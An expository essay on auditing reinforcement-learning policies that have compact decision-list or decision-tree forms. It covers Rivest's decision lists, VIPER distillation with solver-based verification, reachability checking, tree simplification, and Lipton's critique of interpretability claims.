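# Whether learned policies with compact decision-list forms can be audited

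## What a decision list is, and what it means to audit a policy

A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules that ends in a default. Its output is the one given by the first rule whose condition holds, or the default if no condition holds. Rivest introduced the form in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987) as a class of concepts that a program can learn efficiently from examples.

People who check learned policies have since become interested in decision lists. A policy is a function from what a system observes to the action it takes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) also allows policies that choose at random with set probabilities, but the policies discussed here are deterministic, so the same observation always leads to the same action. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and collects rewards, the policy is usually a neural network.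 Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to balance a pole on a moving cart. Even these have more than 4,000 weights, and a person who reads the weights one by one learns almost nothing about when the cart will go left. For some policies, though, a short decision list gives the same action on every input, or on nearly every input. Researchers disagree about how much such a list helps someone check the policy.

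### The parts of a list

Take a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. It observes three yes/no features, and its policy is this list:

1. stop signal: stop
2. battery low: move
3. person near: stop
4. otherwise: move

The battery rule is there, say, so that the robot gets to its charger before it dies in the corridor.

A literal is a yes/no feature or its negation, such as "battery low" or "battery not low". A numerical reading becomes a yes/no feature through a threshold ("charge below 15 per cent"). A rule pairs a conjunction of literals, meaning one or more literals joined by "and", with an output. Written out, a decision list with $r$ rules before its default is

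$$(f_1, v_1),\ (f_2, v_2),\ \dots,\ (f_r, v_r),\ (\text{true}, v_{r+1})$$

where each $f_j$ is a conjunction and each $v_j$ an output. The output on an input $x$ is $v_j$ for the smallest $j$ with $f_j(x) = 1$. The last condition is always true, so every input gets an output. Rivest worked with two outputs only, which is enough for a robot that stops or moves. A policy with more actions fits the same scheme, since one can single out the action of interest and lump the others together, a step that Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, use to extend their own algorithms for single lists and trees.

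How short a list is depends on $r$, the number of rules before the default, and $k$, the largest number of literals in any rule. The robot's list has $r = 3$ and $k = 1$. The class $k$-DL contains every function that has a decision list with at most $k$ literals per rule, and it puts no separate limit on $r$. A small $k$ alone therefore does not make a list short. With 100 features and $k = 2$, a list can have 20,000 rules without repeating a condition.

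Rivest suggests reading a decision list as a general pattern preceded by its exceptions. The robot's general pattern is to move. This ordering keeps the rules short, but every rule after the first depends on conditions it doesn't state. For example, "Person near: stop" applies only when there is no stop signal and the battery is not low.

### Auditing the robot

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most capable AI systems, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that applicable standards are met. A narrower definition is enough for a single policy. Auditing a policy means checking, with evidence that others can examine, whether it meets a stated requirement, such as "never move when a person is near".

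Only two lines of the list end in "move", the battery rule and the default. An input reaches the default only if the person rule did not apply, so nobody is near and the default cannot violate the requirement. But an input reaches the battery rule whenever there is no stop signal, even if a person is near. So when there is no stop signal, the battery is low and a person is near, the robot moves and violates the requirement.

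The repair is to swap rules two and three, so that the person rule comes before the battery rule.

| Stop signal | Battery low | Person near | Original list | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | either | stop | stop |
| no | yes | yes | **move** | stop |
| no | yes | no | move | move |
| no | no | yes | stop | stop |
| no | no | no | move | move |

The swap changes the action on one of the eight possible inputs, the one that broke the requirement. Anyone with the list can repeat the check in a minute. The swap also leaves the battery rule directly above a default with the same output, so deleting the rule would no longer change any action.

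The audit covers the feature "person near" but not the sensor that sets it, and a sensor that misses a child behind a trolley will set the feature to "no". Rivest assumes that the given features are enough to define the concept. An auditor of a real robot would have to check the sensor separately.

### How much a list can express

Rivest compared $k$-DL with three other ways of writing a yes/no function. The first, $k$-DNF, outputs "yes" if at least one of several conjunctions, each with at most $k$ literals, is true. A $k$-DNF formula can be written as a decision list by making each conjunction a rule that outputs "yes" and setting the default to "no".

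A $k$-CNF formula is an "and" of "ors". Several conditions must all hold, and each can be met in at most $k$ ways. A condition fails only when all its alternatives fail, and that joint failure is a conjunction of at most $k$ literals. So each condition becomes a rule that outputs "no" when the condition fails, and the default output is "yes".

The third class is decision trees of depth $k$. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, branching on each result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Each path from the top to a leaf is a conjunction of at most $k$ literals. Rivest's theorems show that $k$-DL contains all three classes. They also show that, when there are at least three features and $k$ is less than the number of features, $k$-DL contains functions that none of the three can express with the same $k$.

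The robot is a small example. Under its original list, it moves when there is no stop signal and either the battery is low or nobody is near. As an "or" of "ands", that becomes "no stop signal and battery low, or no stop signal and no person near", with two literals in each conjunction. The "and" of "ors" also needs a condition with two alternatives. The decision list needs only one literal per rule because a rule applies only if no earlier rule did.

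*Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) corrected a mistake in one of Rivest's proofs, though his containments still hold. The proof relied on prime implicants. A prime implicant of a function is a conjunction that guarantees the answer "yes" but stops guaranteeing it if any literal is dropped. Rivest claimed that a function with a prime implicant of $t$ literals has no $k$-DNF form for any $k$ below $t$. Kohavi and Benson gave a counterexample, a function that has a prime implicant of four literals and also a 3-DNF form. The claim does hold for a prime implicant that covers some input no other prime implicant covers, and with that restriction they proved more than Rivest had set out to prove. A function of $n$ features that copies the first feature, but reverses it when all the others are true, needs only two literals per rule as a decision list, whereas both unordered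 forms need a conjunction or a condition with all $n$ literals.

### From trees to lists

Most of the experimental evidence concerns trees. Saulières counts 34 works published up to 2024 that describe a trained policy by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to it. Seventeen use decision trees and two use rules. The implications of the tree experiments for decision lists therefore depend on how a tree is converted into a list.

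The plain method is one rule per leaf: join the tests along the path with "and", and attach the leaf's output. Suppose the robot's policy came as a tree that tests the stop signal, then the battery, then the person. It has four leaves, and the rules read:

- stop signal: stop
- no stop signal and battery low: move
- no stop signal and battery not low and person near: stop
- no stop signal and battery not low and no person near: move

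Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so these rules would work in any order, and the last can serve as the default. But $k$ rises from 1 to 3, even though the policy is the same.

A better conversion comes from an observation Blum made in 1992. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* states it as a bound: any tree of size $s$ has an equivalent list of length $s$ with at most $\log s$ literals per rule. In a tree with $s$ leaves, some leaf lies at depth $\log_2 s$ or less, because a binary tree whose leaves all lay deeper would have more than $s$ of them. The conversion writes the rule for that leaf first. Since this rule handles every input that reaches the leaf, the last test on the path is no longer needed. The conversion replaces that test with its other branch and repeats the process on the smaller tree. On the robot's tree, this procedure gives back the original list, with one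 literal in each rule.

At realistic sizes, a decision list can have short rules but many of them. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes its decision trees, which have fewer than 1,000 nodes, as relatively small. These trees were trained to imitate neural-network policies, a technique called distillation. A binary tree of that size can have 500 leaves. Blum's conversion turns it into a list whose rules have at most eight literals each, which a person can take in, but there may be some 500 rules, and the meaning of each depends on all the rules above it.

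### What an auditor may ask

The requirement "Never move when a person is near" forbids an action. An auditor needs only the function from inputs to actions to check this kind of requirement. How often a violating input occurs doesn't matter, because a single one is enough to fail the policy.

An auditor may instead want to know which features matter, for instance whether a lending policy depends on an applicant's sex. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) studies this using sufficient reasons, the minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a decision. A decision is biased if every one of its sufficient reasons includes a protected feature. A classifier is biased if it can make a biased decision about anyone. In the paper's example, an applicant called Lisa is admitted for two sufficient reasons, only one of which involves a protected feature. Her admission is therefore unbiased, but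 the classifier is biased because another applicant's result could depend on that feature.

The same is true of the robot's battery. In the original list, no stop signal with a low battery is a sufficient reason to move, and so is no stop signal with nobody near. When all three conditions hold, charging the battery makes no difference, and the robot still moves. But if there is no stop signal and a person is near, whether the robot stops depends only on the battery. After the swap, the battery never makes any difference, although the list still mentions it. So finding the features a policy depends on takes more than noting which ones its list mentions.

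Comparing rates across groups requires knowing how often each input occurs and for whom, which the list does not contain. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that most group fairness criteria compare two conditional rates. Demographic parity, for example, compares how often each group receives the favourable outcome. Suppose the robot reaches the east wing late in its round, and its battery is low in 20 per cent of its encounters with people there, against 5 per cent in the west wing. Leaving aside encounters with a stop signal, a robot following the original list would move close to people four times as often in the east wing, even though no rule mentions a wing. An auditor with a perfect copy of the list but no data on encounters could not find this difference.

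Behaviour over time needs yet more. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, check tree policies by computing, step by step, which states the system can reach:

$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) \mid s \in S_i \,\}$$

Here $S_0$ is the set of start states, $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ is the environment's dynamics, which determine how each action changes the state. A decision list gives only $\pi$, but the calculation also needs $S_0$ and $f$. For example, the repaired robot now stops for anyone nearby, so on a busy afternoon it may stand still until its battery is flat. Whether it does depends on how long people linger and how fast the battery drains, which the list doesn't specify. Good average performance can't replace the calculation either. On the pole-balancing task, König and colleagues could not prove that any tested policy with near-maximal reward was safe for the full 200 steps,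 and for one the proof covered only 27. Their method overestimates the set of reachable states, so a failed proof does not mean that the pole would fall.

A policy can therefore pass on one of these questions and fail on another, or a question can remain unsettled. Liu makes a related point about rule descriptions of policies, splitting auditability into six separately measured properties and arguing that success on one does not justify claiming another.

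### What the auditor has to work with

The answers also depend on what the auditor can access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where auditors can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where they have the full system, including its weights. If a policy has a compact rule form, the auditor could also have the list itself.

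An auditor can use the list to reason about whole sets of inputs at once, as in the check of the robot's two "move" lines. The conclusion carries over to the robot itself only if the list is what controls it. If a neural network controls the robot and the list is a surrogate, how far the auditor can rely on the list depends on its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Even high fidelity can miss an important difference. The robot's original and repaired lists differ on the one input that matters, but they agree on the other seven of the eight inputs, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent if all inputs count equally.

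An auditor with the weights has the real policy, but nobody can read the weights as rules. Casper and colleagues argue that access to the weights still makes audits much stronger, because auditors can study the network's internal workings and use gradients, which show how a small change in the input changes the output, to search for inputs that cause failures.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system, because its outputs are concrete evidence about that particular system. Eight queries are enough to learn the robot's action on every possible input. With thirty features, the same exhaustive check would take more than a billion queries, though learning theorists have shown that far fewer are sometimes enough if they are well chosen. Queries are much better for checking rates than for ruling out forbidden actions. In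 *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor queries a deployed classifier on inputs from a fixed pool until the evidence is strong enough to decide whether a gap between groups is within a set tolerance. But a sample that estimates a rate well can still miss the one input on which a robot drives at somebody. The party answering the queries can also mislead the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses platforms that alter their outputs to pass a fairness audit.

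Bastani and colleagues argue that tree policies are worth having because their structure lets an auditor prove properties that are very hard to prove of a neural network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out that the rules extracted from trained policies often remain too complex for people to understand. Readers who give this problem much weight will doubt that proving a few stated properties amounts to knowing what the policy does.

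## The view that short rules make a policy checkable

The case for short rules as an aid to checking depends on solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, so nobody has to read the rules. An auditor writes "the policy breaks the requirement" as a formula and runs a solver on it. If the solver finds such values, they describe an input on which the policy fails. If it proves that none exist, the requirement holds on every input, including those nobody would have thought to test.

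For the hospital robot the formula fits on one line. Let $s$, $b$ and $p$ stand for "stop signal", "battery low" and "person near", and write $\neg$ for "not", $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or". Under the original list the robot moves exactly when $\neg s \wedge (b \vee \neg p)$ is true. It therefore breaks the requirement "never move when a person is near" whenever

$$\neg s \wedge (b \vee \neg p) \wedge p$$

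is true. A solver returns $s$ false, $b$ true and $p$ true, which is the input that the check by hand turned up. After the swap of rules two and three, the robot moves only when $\neg s \wedge \neg p$ is true. Adding "and $p$" to that gives a contradiction, so no values satisfy the formula, and the requirement is proved.

Encoding a decision list as a formula to check it is more work than necessary when there are only three features. It becomes useful when the list has several hundred rules and a person reading it would soon lose track. Each rule tests a few thresholds and gives one fixed action, so the formula grows only in proportion to the list. Some questions about decision lists are still hard to answer in the worst case, but exact checks become difficult sooner for neural networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026)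 notes that the computation needed to check a network exactly grows exponentially with its size in the worst case.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues published VIPER, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree, and ran solvers on the resulting tree. Later work on verifying tree policies still uses VIPER as a baseline.

### From a network to a tree

VIPER starts with a network that has learned the task and uses it as a teacher for a tree, because good tree policies are hard to train directly. On the pole-balancing task, an older method that trains a tree by reinforcement learning reached a reward of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs.

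The obvious way to copy a teacher is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This tends to fail. The tree makes a small mistake, the mistake takes it to a state the network never visited, and nothing in its training data covers that state. VIPER borrows a remedy from DAgger, an earlier algorithm for learning by imitation, and collects the states that the student visits. Each round goes like this:

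1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. (In the first round, the network itself runs.)
2. Label each of these states with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds, and draw a training sample in which a state appears in proportion to its weight.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds for the Atari game Pong and recorded ten runs in each.

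The weights in step 3 are what VIPER adds to DAgger. The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward to expect from $s$ onwards if the network chooses every action, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total to expect if the next action is $a$ and the network chooses all the later ones. The difference is the most reward that a single wrong action in $s$ can lose. When the pole is nearly upright, the weight is close to zero because the network can correct a wrong push a moment later. If the pole is about to tip over, a wrong push ends the run, so the weight equals all the reward still to come.

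### Why the weighting keeps trees small

CART grows a tree by adding tests where similar states in the training data have different actions. If every state counts equally, many of those tests copy choices that don't affect the score. The weights make such states rare in the sample, so the tree doesn't have to match the choices there exactly.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which a learner that only counts disagreements with the teacher chooses the wrong policy. In a corridor, walking left and stepping down through an exit just before the end earns $T$ points. Reaching the right-hand end earns $T - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is less than one point, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. The policy "always go left" agrees with the best policy in every state it passes through except the one next to the exit, yet it earns nothing. "Always go right" disagrees with the best policy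 almost everywhere but earns only $\alpha$ less. The learner therefore chooses "always go left", but would choose "always go right" if it weighted disagreements by the points they lose.

The same reasoning gives a bound on how far the student falls short of the teacher. With the weights, this bound grows only in proportion to the length of a run, provided the student is accurate in the states that matter. If the student is trained only to agree with the teacher, the bound can grow with the square of the length, because one early mistake may lose all the reward that follows. But the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic version of the algorithm that the theorem covers.

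In practice the difference was large. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score in Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They think the gap is probably due to VIPER's accuracy in critical states. The 769-node tree has 385 leaves, so Blum's conversion gives a decision list of about 385 rules. A good policy is not guaranteed to have a tree even this small. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose actions are continuous forces, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

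### Joining the policy to its surroundings

The requirement "never move when a person is near" applies to one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues call checking such a requirement step-wise and contrast it with multi-step checks, which cover what can happen as the policy and its environment act on each other. For a multi-step check, the solver must be given the environment's dynamics as well as the rules.

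Bastani and colleagues showed how to combine the two on a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a frictionless screen with walls at the top and sides, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The policy must never let the ball reach the bottom without hitting the paddle.

A claim that something never happens covers infinitely many steps, and no solver can write them all out. It is enough to prove that a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, because the same argument then applies again. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and back.

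Within each leaf of the tree the policy takes one fixed action, and between bounces the ball travels in a straight line. The state space therefore splits into pieces $S_1, S_2, \dots$, and within each piece $S_i$ the next state is a linear function of the present one, with coefficients $\beta_i$. The condition that the state at step $t$ follows correctly from the state before is

$$\varphi_t = \bigvee_i \left( s_{t-1} \in S_i \,\wedge\, s_t = \beta_i^{\top} s_{t-1} \right)$$

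(The paper prints an implication where this formula has "and". Taken literally, that version would be true of any two states, so it must be a slip.) Now let $\psi_t$ mean "the ball is in the upper half at step $t$". The policy fails if there are states $s_0, \dots, s_{40}$ that satisfy

$$\psi_0 \wedge \varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{40} \wedge \neg\psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg\psi_{40}$$

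The formula is satisfied when the ball starts in the upper half, every step obeys both the policy and the physics, and the ball doesn't get back. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the policy never loses. If the solver finds states that satisfy it, they give the auditor a failing run, step by step.

The formula gets longer with every step it covers. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) rewrites network controllers as equivalent trees before verifying them. It uses the same unrolled formula and also an alternative that needs less computation. The alternative covers a few steps at a time, computes a set that contains every state the system could have reached, and starts the next few steps from that set. Errors can build up with each repetition, so the sets may include states that the real system never enters.

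### What the solver found

VIPER's tree for toy Pong had 31 nodes and scored the maximum of 250 in tests, as did the network it came from. The solver, Z3, still found a case in which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

Bastani and colleagues studied the failing run and found two separate repairs. For the first, they located a region of states where the tree chose a plainly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that assigns those states a safer one. In a decision list, this amounts to putting a new exception before all the other rules. For the second, they left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle by one unit. They reran the solver after each repair, and both times it proved that the policy never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

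This is the best example in support of the view, since the solver found a fault despite perfect test scores and presented it in a form that a person could act on. However, the original network did not have this fault. VIPER introduced it when copying the network into a tree. The proof covers only the repaired tree, and Bastani and colleagues say they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

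They also verified a policy for a cart that must move to the right while keeping its pole upright. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect reward. As a decision list, it is one rule and a default. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps. It also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate as long as the pole stays close to upright.

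Bastani and colleagues also tried to show that a pole-balancing policy was stable, meaning that from any state close enough to the balanced position the system settles back into it. The tree they extracted and the original network both earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required that the pole not fall below a certain height. They had to extract a new tree from a classical controller that has stability guarantees near the balanced position. The new tree's leaves hold linear formulas for the force, so it is more complex than a decision list with fixed outputs. They proved this tree stable in a small region around the balanced position. The proof took 3.9 seconds and again relied on an approximation of the dynamics.

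### Atari Pong and the missing dynamics

The 769-node tree plays the real Atari game, except that it receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. It won every point in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that it always would, because they had no model of the game's dynamics to put into the formula.

They checked its robustness instead, which can be done without using the dynamics. A policy is $\varepsilon$-robust at a state if it takes the same action at every state whose coordinates each differ from that state's by at most $\varepsilon$. This is simple to calculate for a tree because the thresholds on the way to a leaf bound a box of states. A program can compute the distance from the state to the nearest point of each box that gives a different action, then take the smallest distance. At five randomly chosen states this took just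 under 2.9 seconds per state, and the largest safe $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

For comparison, they trained a network on the same features and checked it at the same five states with Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It located the nearest point where the action changes only to within 0.1, while the calculation for the tree was accurate to 0.00001.

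These 2018 figures are a poor guide to how far apart trees and networks are today, because they compare two pieces of software as well as two kinds of policy, and the software for networks has changed a great deal since. Developers now enter their verifiers in a regular competition with standard formats and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Marzari and colleagues compared current tools on networks trained by reinforcement learning and found that methods that compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's outputs handled large numbers of checks consistently better than exact solvers did.

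Robustness is also a weak substitute for correctness, because a tree that moves the paddle the wrong way throughout a region of states is still perfectly robust in the middle of that region. Bastani and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an auditor will have a model of the dynamics, since engineers have models of most real robots. Marzari and colleagues are less comfortable with this assumption. They observe that most verification methods make it, even though real systems meet disturbances, change over time and depart from their models. They list guarantees under such conditions among the field's open problems.

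### Beyond the first ten steps

König and colleagues used VESPA to test how much a safety proof for ten steps is worth. They trained 21 new trees with VIPER on the standard pole-balancing task and picked three with nearly perfect rewards. They added three policies from SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. They could not prove these policies safe for all 200 steps, but all six passed the check for ten.

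König and colleagues found runs that failed before step 200 for two of the three VIPER trees, so the missing proofs for those two reflected real faults. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. König and colleagues tested new trees, so the old proof for the three-node tree still holds, but it covers very little.

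Their verifier gets further than ten steps because it uses the tree's thresholds directly. It starts with a box that contains all the starting states and cuts it at the thresholds into smaller boxes, each with a single action. It then moves each smaller box forward by one step of the dynamics, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. The cutting is exact because each leaf's region of states is a box, so only the enclosing adds states that the system can't reach. The median excess per step was at most 0.02 per cent of the box's width, but the excess accumulates when a box slightly overlaps a neighbouring region, because the verifier must then apply that region's action as well.

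VESPA also automates the kind of repair that Bastani and colleagues made by hand. When a box leaves the safe region, the program traces it back ten steps and starts half of the new training runs from the states it finds there. Across 48 runs on the pole-balancing task, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Further training that ignored the counterexamples raised it to at least 85.2. Both figures are lower bounds because the verifier often ran out of memory, including in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples. The safer trees also earned a lower average reward, 423 out of 500, down from 496.

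The results were better for a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car had to reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, and none of the twelve original trees met this requirement. After at most five rounds of repair, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof covering all the starting positions and the full 200 steps, against 46 of 60 when training ignored the counterexamples. These are complete proofs of a closed-loop property for policies made of explicit rules, which is what advocates of this view promised. However, the car's state has only two dimensions, position and speed, and König and colleagues acknowledge that the effort grows with the number of dimensions and the size of the tree.

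### Fewer rules at a stated price

Since larger trees are harder to check, it would help to have a way of shrinking them that doesn't cost the guarantee. For systems with a finite number of states, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) offer one in *dtControl 2+ε*. Their tool belongs to a line of work that began with engineering controllers and involves no neural network. The user supplies a Markov decision process, a model that lists the system's states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. A program called Storm then computes the best possible policy, which comes out as a table with one row per state and sometimes millions of rows. The earlier tool, dtControl 2, rewrote such tables as trees without changing a single decision. The new one may change decisions as long as the loss stays within a limit that the user sets:

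$$|V^{\mathcal{T}}(\bar{s}) - V(\bar{s})| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the initial state, $V(\bar{s})$ is the best value achievable from that state, such as the probability of reaching a goal, and $V^{\mathcal{T}}(\bar{s})$ is the value the tree achieves.

Most of the reduction in size comes from leaving out decisions that don't matter. The tool drops states that the system can't reach from the initial state under the permitted actions, states in which every action is equally good, and states from which even the worst possible behaviour would lower the value by less than $\varepsilon$. Where several actions are equally good, it keeps them all open where it can, so that neighbouring states can share an action. It then grows a tree on the remaining states, stops early where nearly all of them share an action, and prunes small trees further. Because some of these shortcuts could lower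 the value by more than $\varepsilon$, Storm computes the value of the finished tree. If the loss is too great, the tool repeats the step more conservatively.

Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Whichever way it tries to go, it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south. A tree for the exact optimal policy has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant decisions brings it down to 21 with no loss at all, and allowing a loss of 0.001 brings it down to five. The robot goes up to the top border, then right, then down. One can write that as a decision list:

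1. at the right border: down
2. at the top border: right
3. otherwise: up

The list is slightly worse than the optimum because the robot risks sliding back into an obstacle on its way up.

Allowing a loss of 0.01 produced trees with at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 standard benchmark models. The number fell to 28 with an allowed loss of 0.000001 and to 15 with no loss allowed. These figures use the best of twelve settings for each model. The tool finished all but one of the benchmarks within 20 minutes.

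In 18 cases the tree at 0.01 was a single node. Such a tree specifies one action, and the system picks at random wherever that action isn't available, so these policies are no longer deterministic. The largest reduction came from a model of five processes competing for a shared resource, where the goal is for process 1 to reach a certain stage. The older tool needed 171,373 nodes because it recorded a decision for every state, but a single rule about process 1 reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever else happens in the system.

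The trees are short because they omit decisions that don't matter for one particular objective and initial state. A decision that makes no difference to whether process 1 reaches its stage could matter a good deal to a different requirement, and an auditor wouldn't find it in the tree. The auditor should also check that the allowed loss suits the requirement. If the best policy never hits an obstacle, a loss of 0.01 still allows the simplified policy to collide in one run out of a hundred.

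### Checking a policy without visible rules

The model checker in this pipeline can evaluate any policy on a finite model, including one that nobody can read, so the tree doesn't need to be short. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a large language model writes the weights of a small neural network directly as numbers, without training. The language model receives a formal description of the environment, the requirement, and the number and size of the network's layers. COOL-MC then starts in the initial state, looks up the network's action, adds every state that could follow, and continues until it has covered every state the policy can reach. Storm computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result and a sample of the network's decisions, then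 edits the weights.

Two language models each produced three networks per task for crossing a slippery grid, driving a taxi, and trading in a simplified stock market. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success before any feedback from the model checker. The task models were small, with at most 14,551 states, and Gross cautions that the language models' training data may have included these environments.

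The model checker had more to do when the taxi faced a stricter requirement, which was to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement with probability 1. In one run, the first network met it even though it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. The procedure then showed the language model where the network departed from the optimal actions. The corrected network agreed with them in 98.4 per cent of the states, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored it to 1. The agreement figure counts every state equally, including many that the taxi never reaches, so a few bad choices on its route can ruin a policy that looks nearly perfect. VIPER's weights address this problem during training, whereas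 here the model checker detected it afterwards.

The checks also held only for the jobs they covered. Gross took the six networks from the original taxi task, all of which had been proved to complete two jobs, and gave them a third. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

These results support the claim that formal checks find faults that scores and agreement rates miss, but they cast some doubt on the claim that an auditor needs short rules to run such checks. Gross points out that a network can encode rules exactly. A rule with two threshold tests takes four units in one layer and one in the next, plus a large weight on the chosen action. The network may well contain such rules, but the model checker doesn't search for them, because it only computes the network's action in one state after another.

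That works as long as there are few enough states to visit. The cart and the car have infinitely many states because their positions and speeds are continuous, so a verifier must check whole regions at a time. Researchers have methods for doing this with networks too, but Marzari and colleagues report that the estimates become more conservative as the number of steps grows. A tree's thresholds already divide the space into boxes with one action each, so a verifier can split the space along them without error.

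## The view that short rules do not make a policy understood

A verifier can prove that a tree policy is safe without anyone understanding the tree. Critics of short rules accept such proofs, but they deny that seeing the rules is enough for a person to understand the policy, meaning to be able to predict what it will do in a new situation or notice a fault nobody thought to check for.

Lipton (2016) made the best-known case for this view in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He observed that researchers called some models interpretable and others not, usually without defining the term precisely enough for the claim to be true or false. He was writing about predictive models and set reinforcement learning aside, but his argument applies unchanged to policies.

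### The work of following a model

In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He calls this property simulatability: given the input and the model's parameters, a person should be able to go through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. Because this depends on the amount of work and not on whether the model uses rules, Lipton concludes that rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

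A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of two units each and two outputs has 22 weights and offsets. Someone with a calculator can work out its action in a few minutes, using 16 multiplications and some additions. Reading all 769 nodes of the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for Atari Pong would take far longer.

Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the computation needed for one output. A balanced tree with 385 leaves contains 384 tests but needs at most nine for any one decision. A decision list can lose this advantage, because a person following it must check and reject every rule before reaching the default. Blum's conversion can therefore turn a decision that took nine tests into one that takes several hundred.

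The weak point in the definition is "reasonable time". Lipton admits that this is subjective, but thinks human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. The robot's three rules and the Pong tree's 385 are about two orders of magnitude apart, so the definition leaves the disputed cases open. In practice, researchers often pick a limit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares models that people regard as interpretable, and caps the depth of ordinary trees to keep them simulatable. A cap on depth limits the work for one decision, but a tree of depth ten can still have 1,024 leaves.

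Lipton's test may also be too weak for an auditor. A clerk could apply the hospital robot's original list correctly for a year without realising that it makes the robot move near people when the battery is low.

### What the ninth rule means

The ninth rule of a decision list fixes the output only if its own condition holds and none of the eight conditions before it does:

$$f_9 \wedge \neg f_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg f_8$$

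The ninth rule in a decision list applies only when its own test passes and the first eight rules fail. If every rule tests one literal, this condition is a conjunction of nine literals, which a patient reader can manage. If every rule tests two, each of the first eight can fail in two ways, because either literal may be false. A reader who writes out the combinations separately can end up with $2^8 = 256$ of them.

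In a medical example from *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), the third rule of a decision list assigns "diabetes" to patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. The two rules before it restrict it to patients who are not at risk of depression and who are not smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore measure a rule's length by counting the literals in it and in all the rules above it. By this count, the rules in an 11-rule list for medical diagnosis averaged 8.5 literals. Their alternative is a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules, and the 12 rules of their set for the same data averaged 3.2. In a list of 385 rules, the average would be 193 even if each rule tested a single literal.

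The count overstates the work of finding the policy's output for a single input. A reader starts at the top of the list and stops at the first rule that applies, without rereading the earlier rules for each later one. The full count applies to a reader who wants to know when, in general, the policy takes a certain action.

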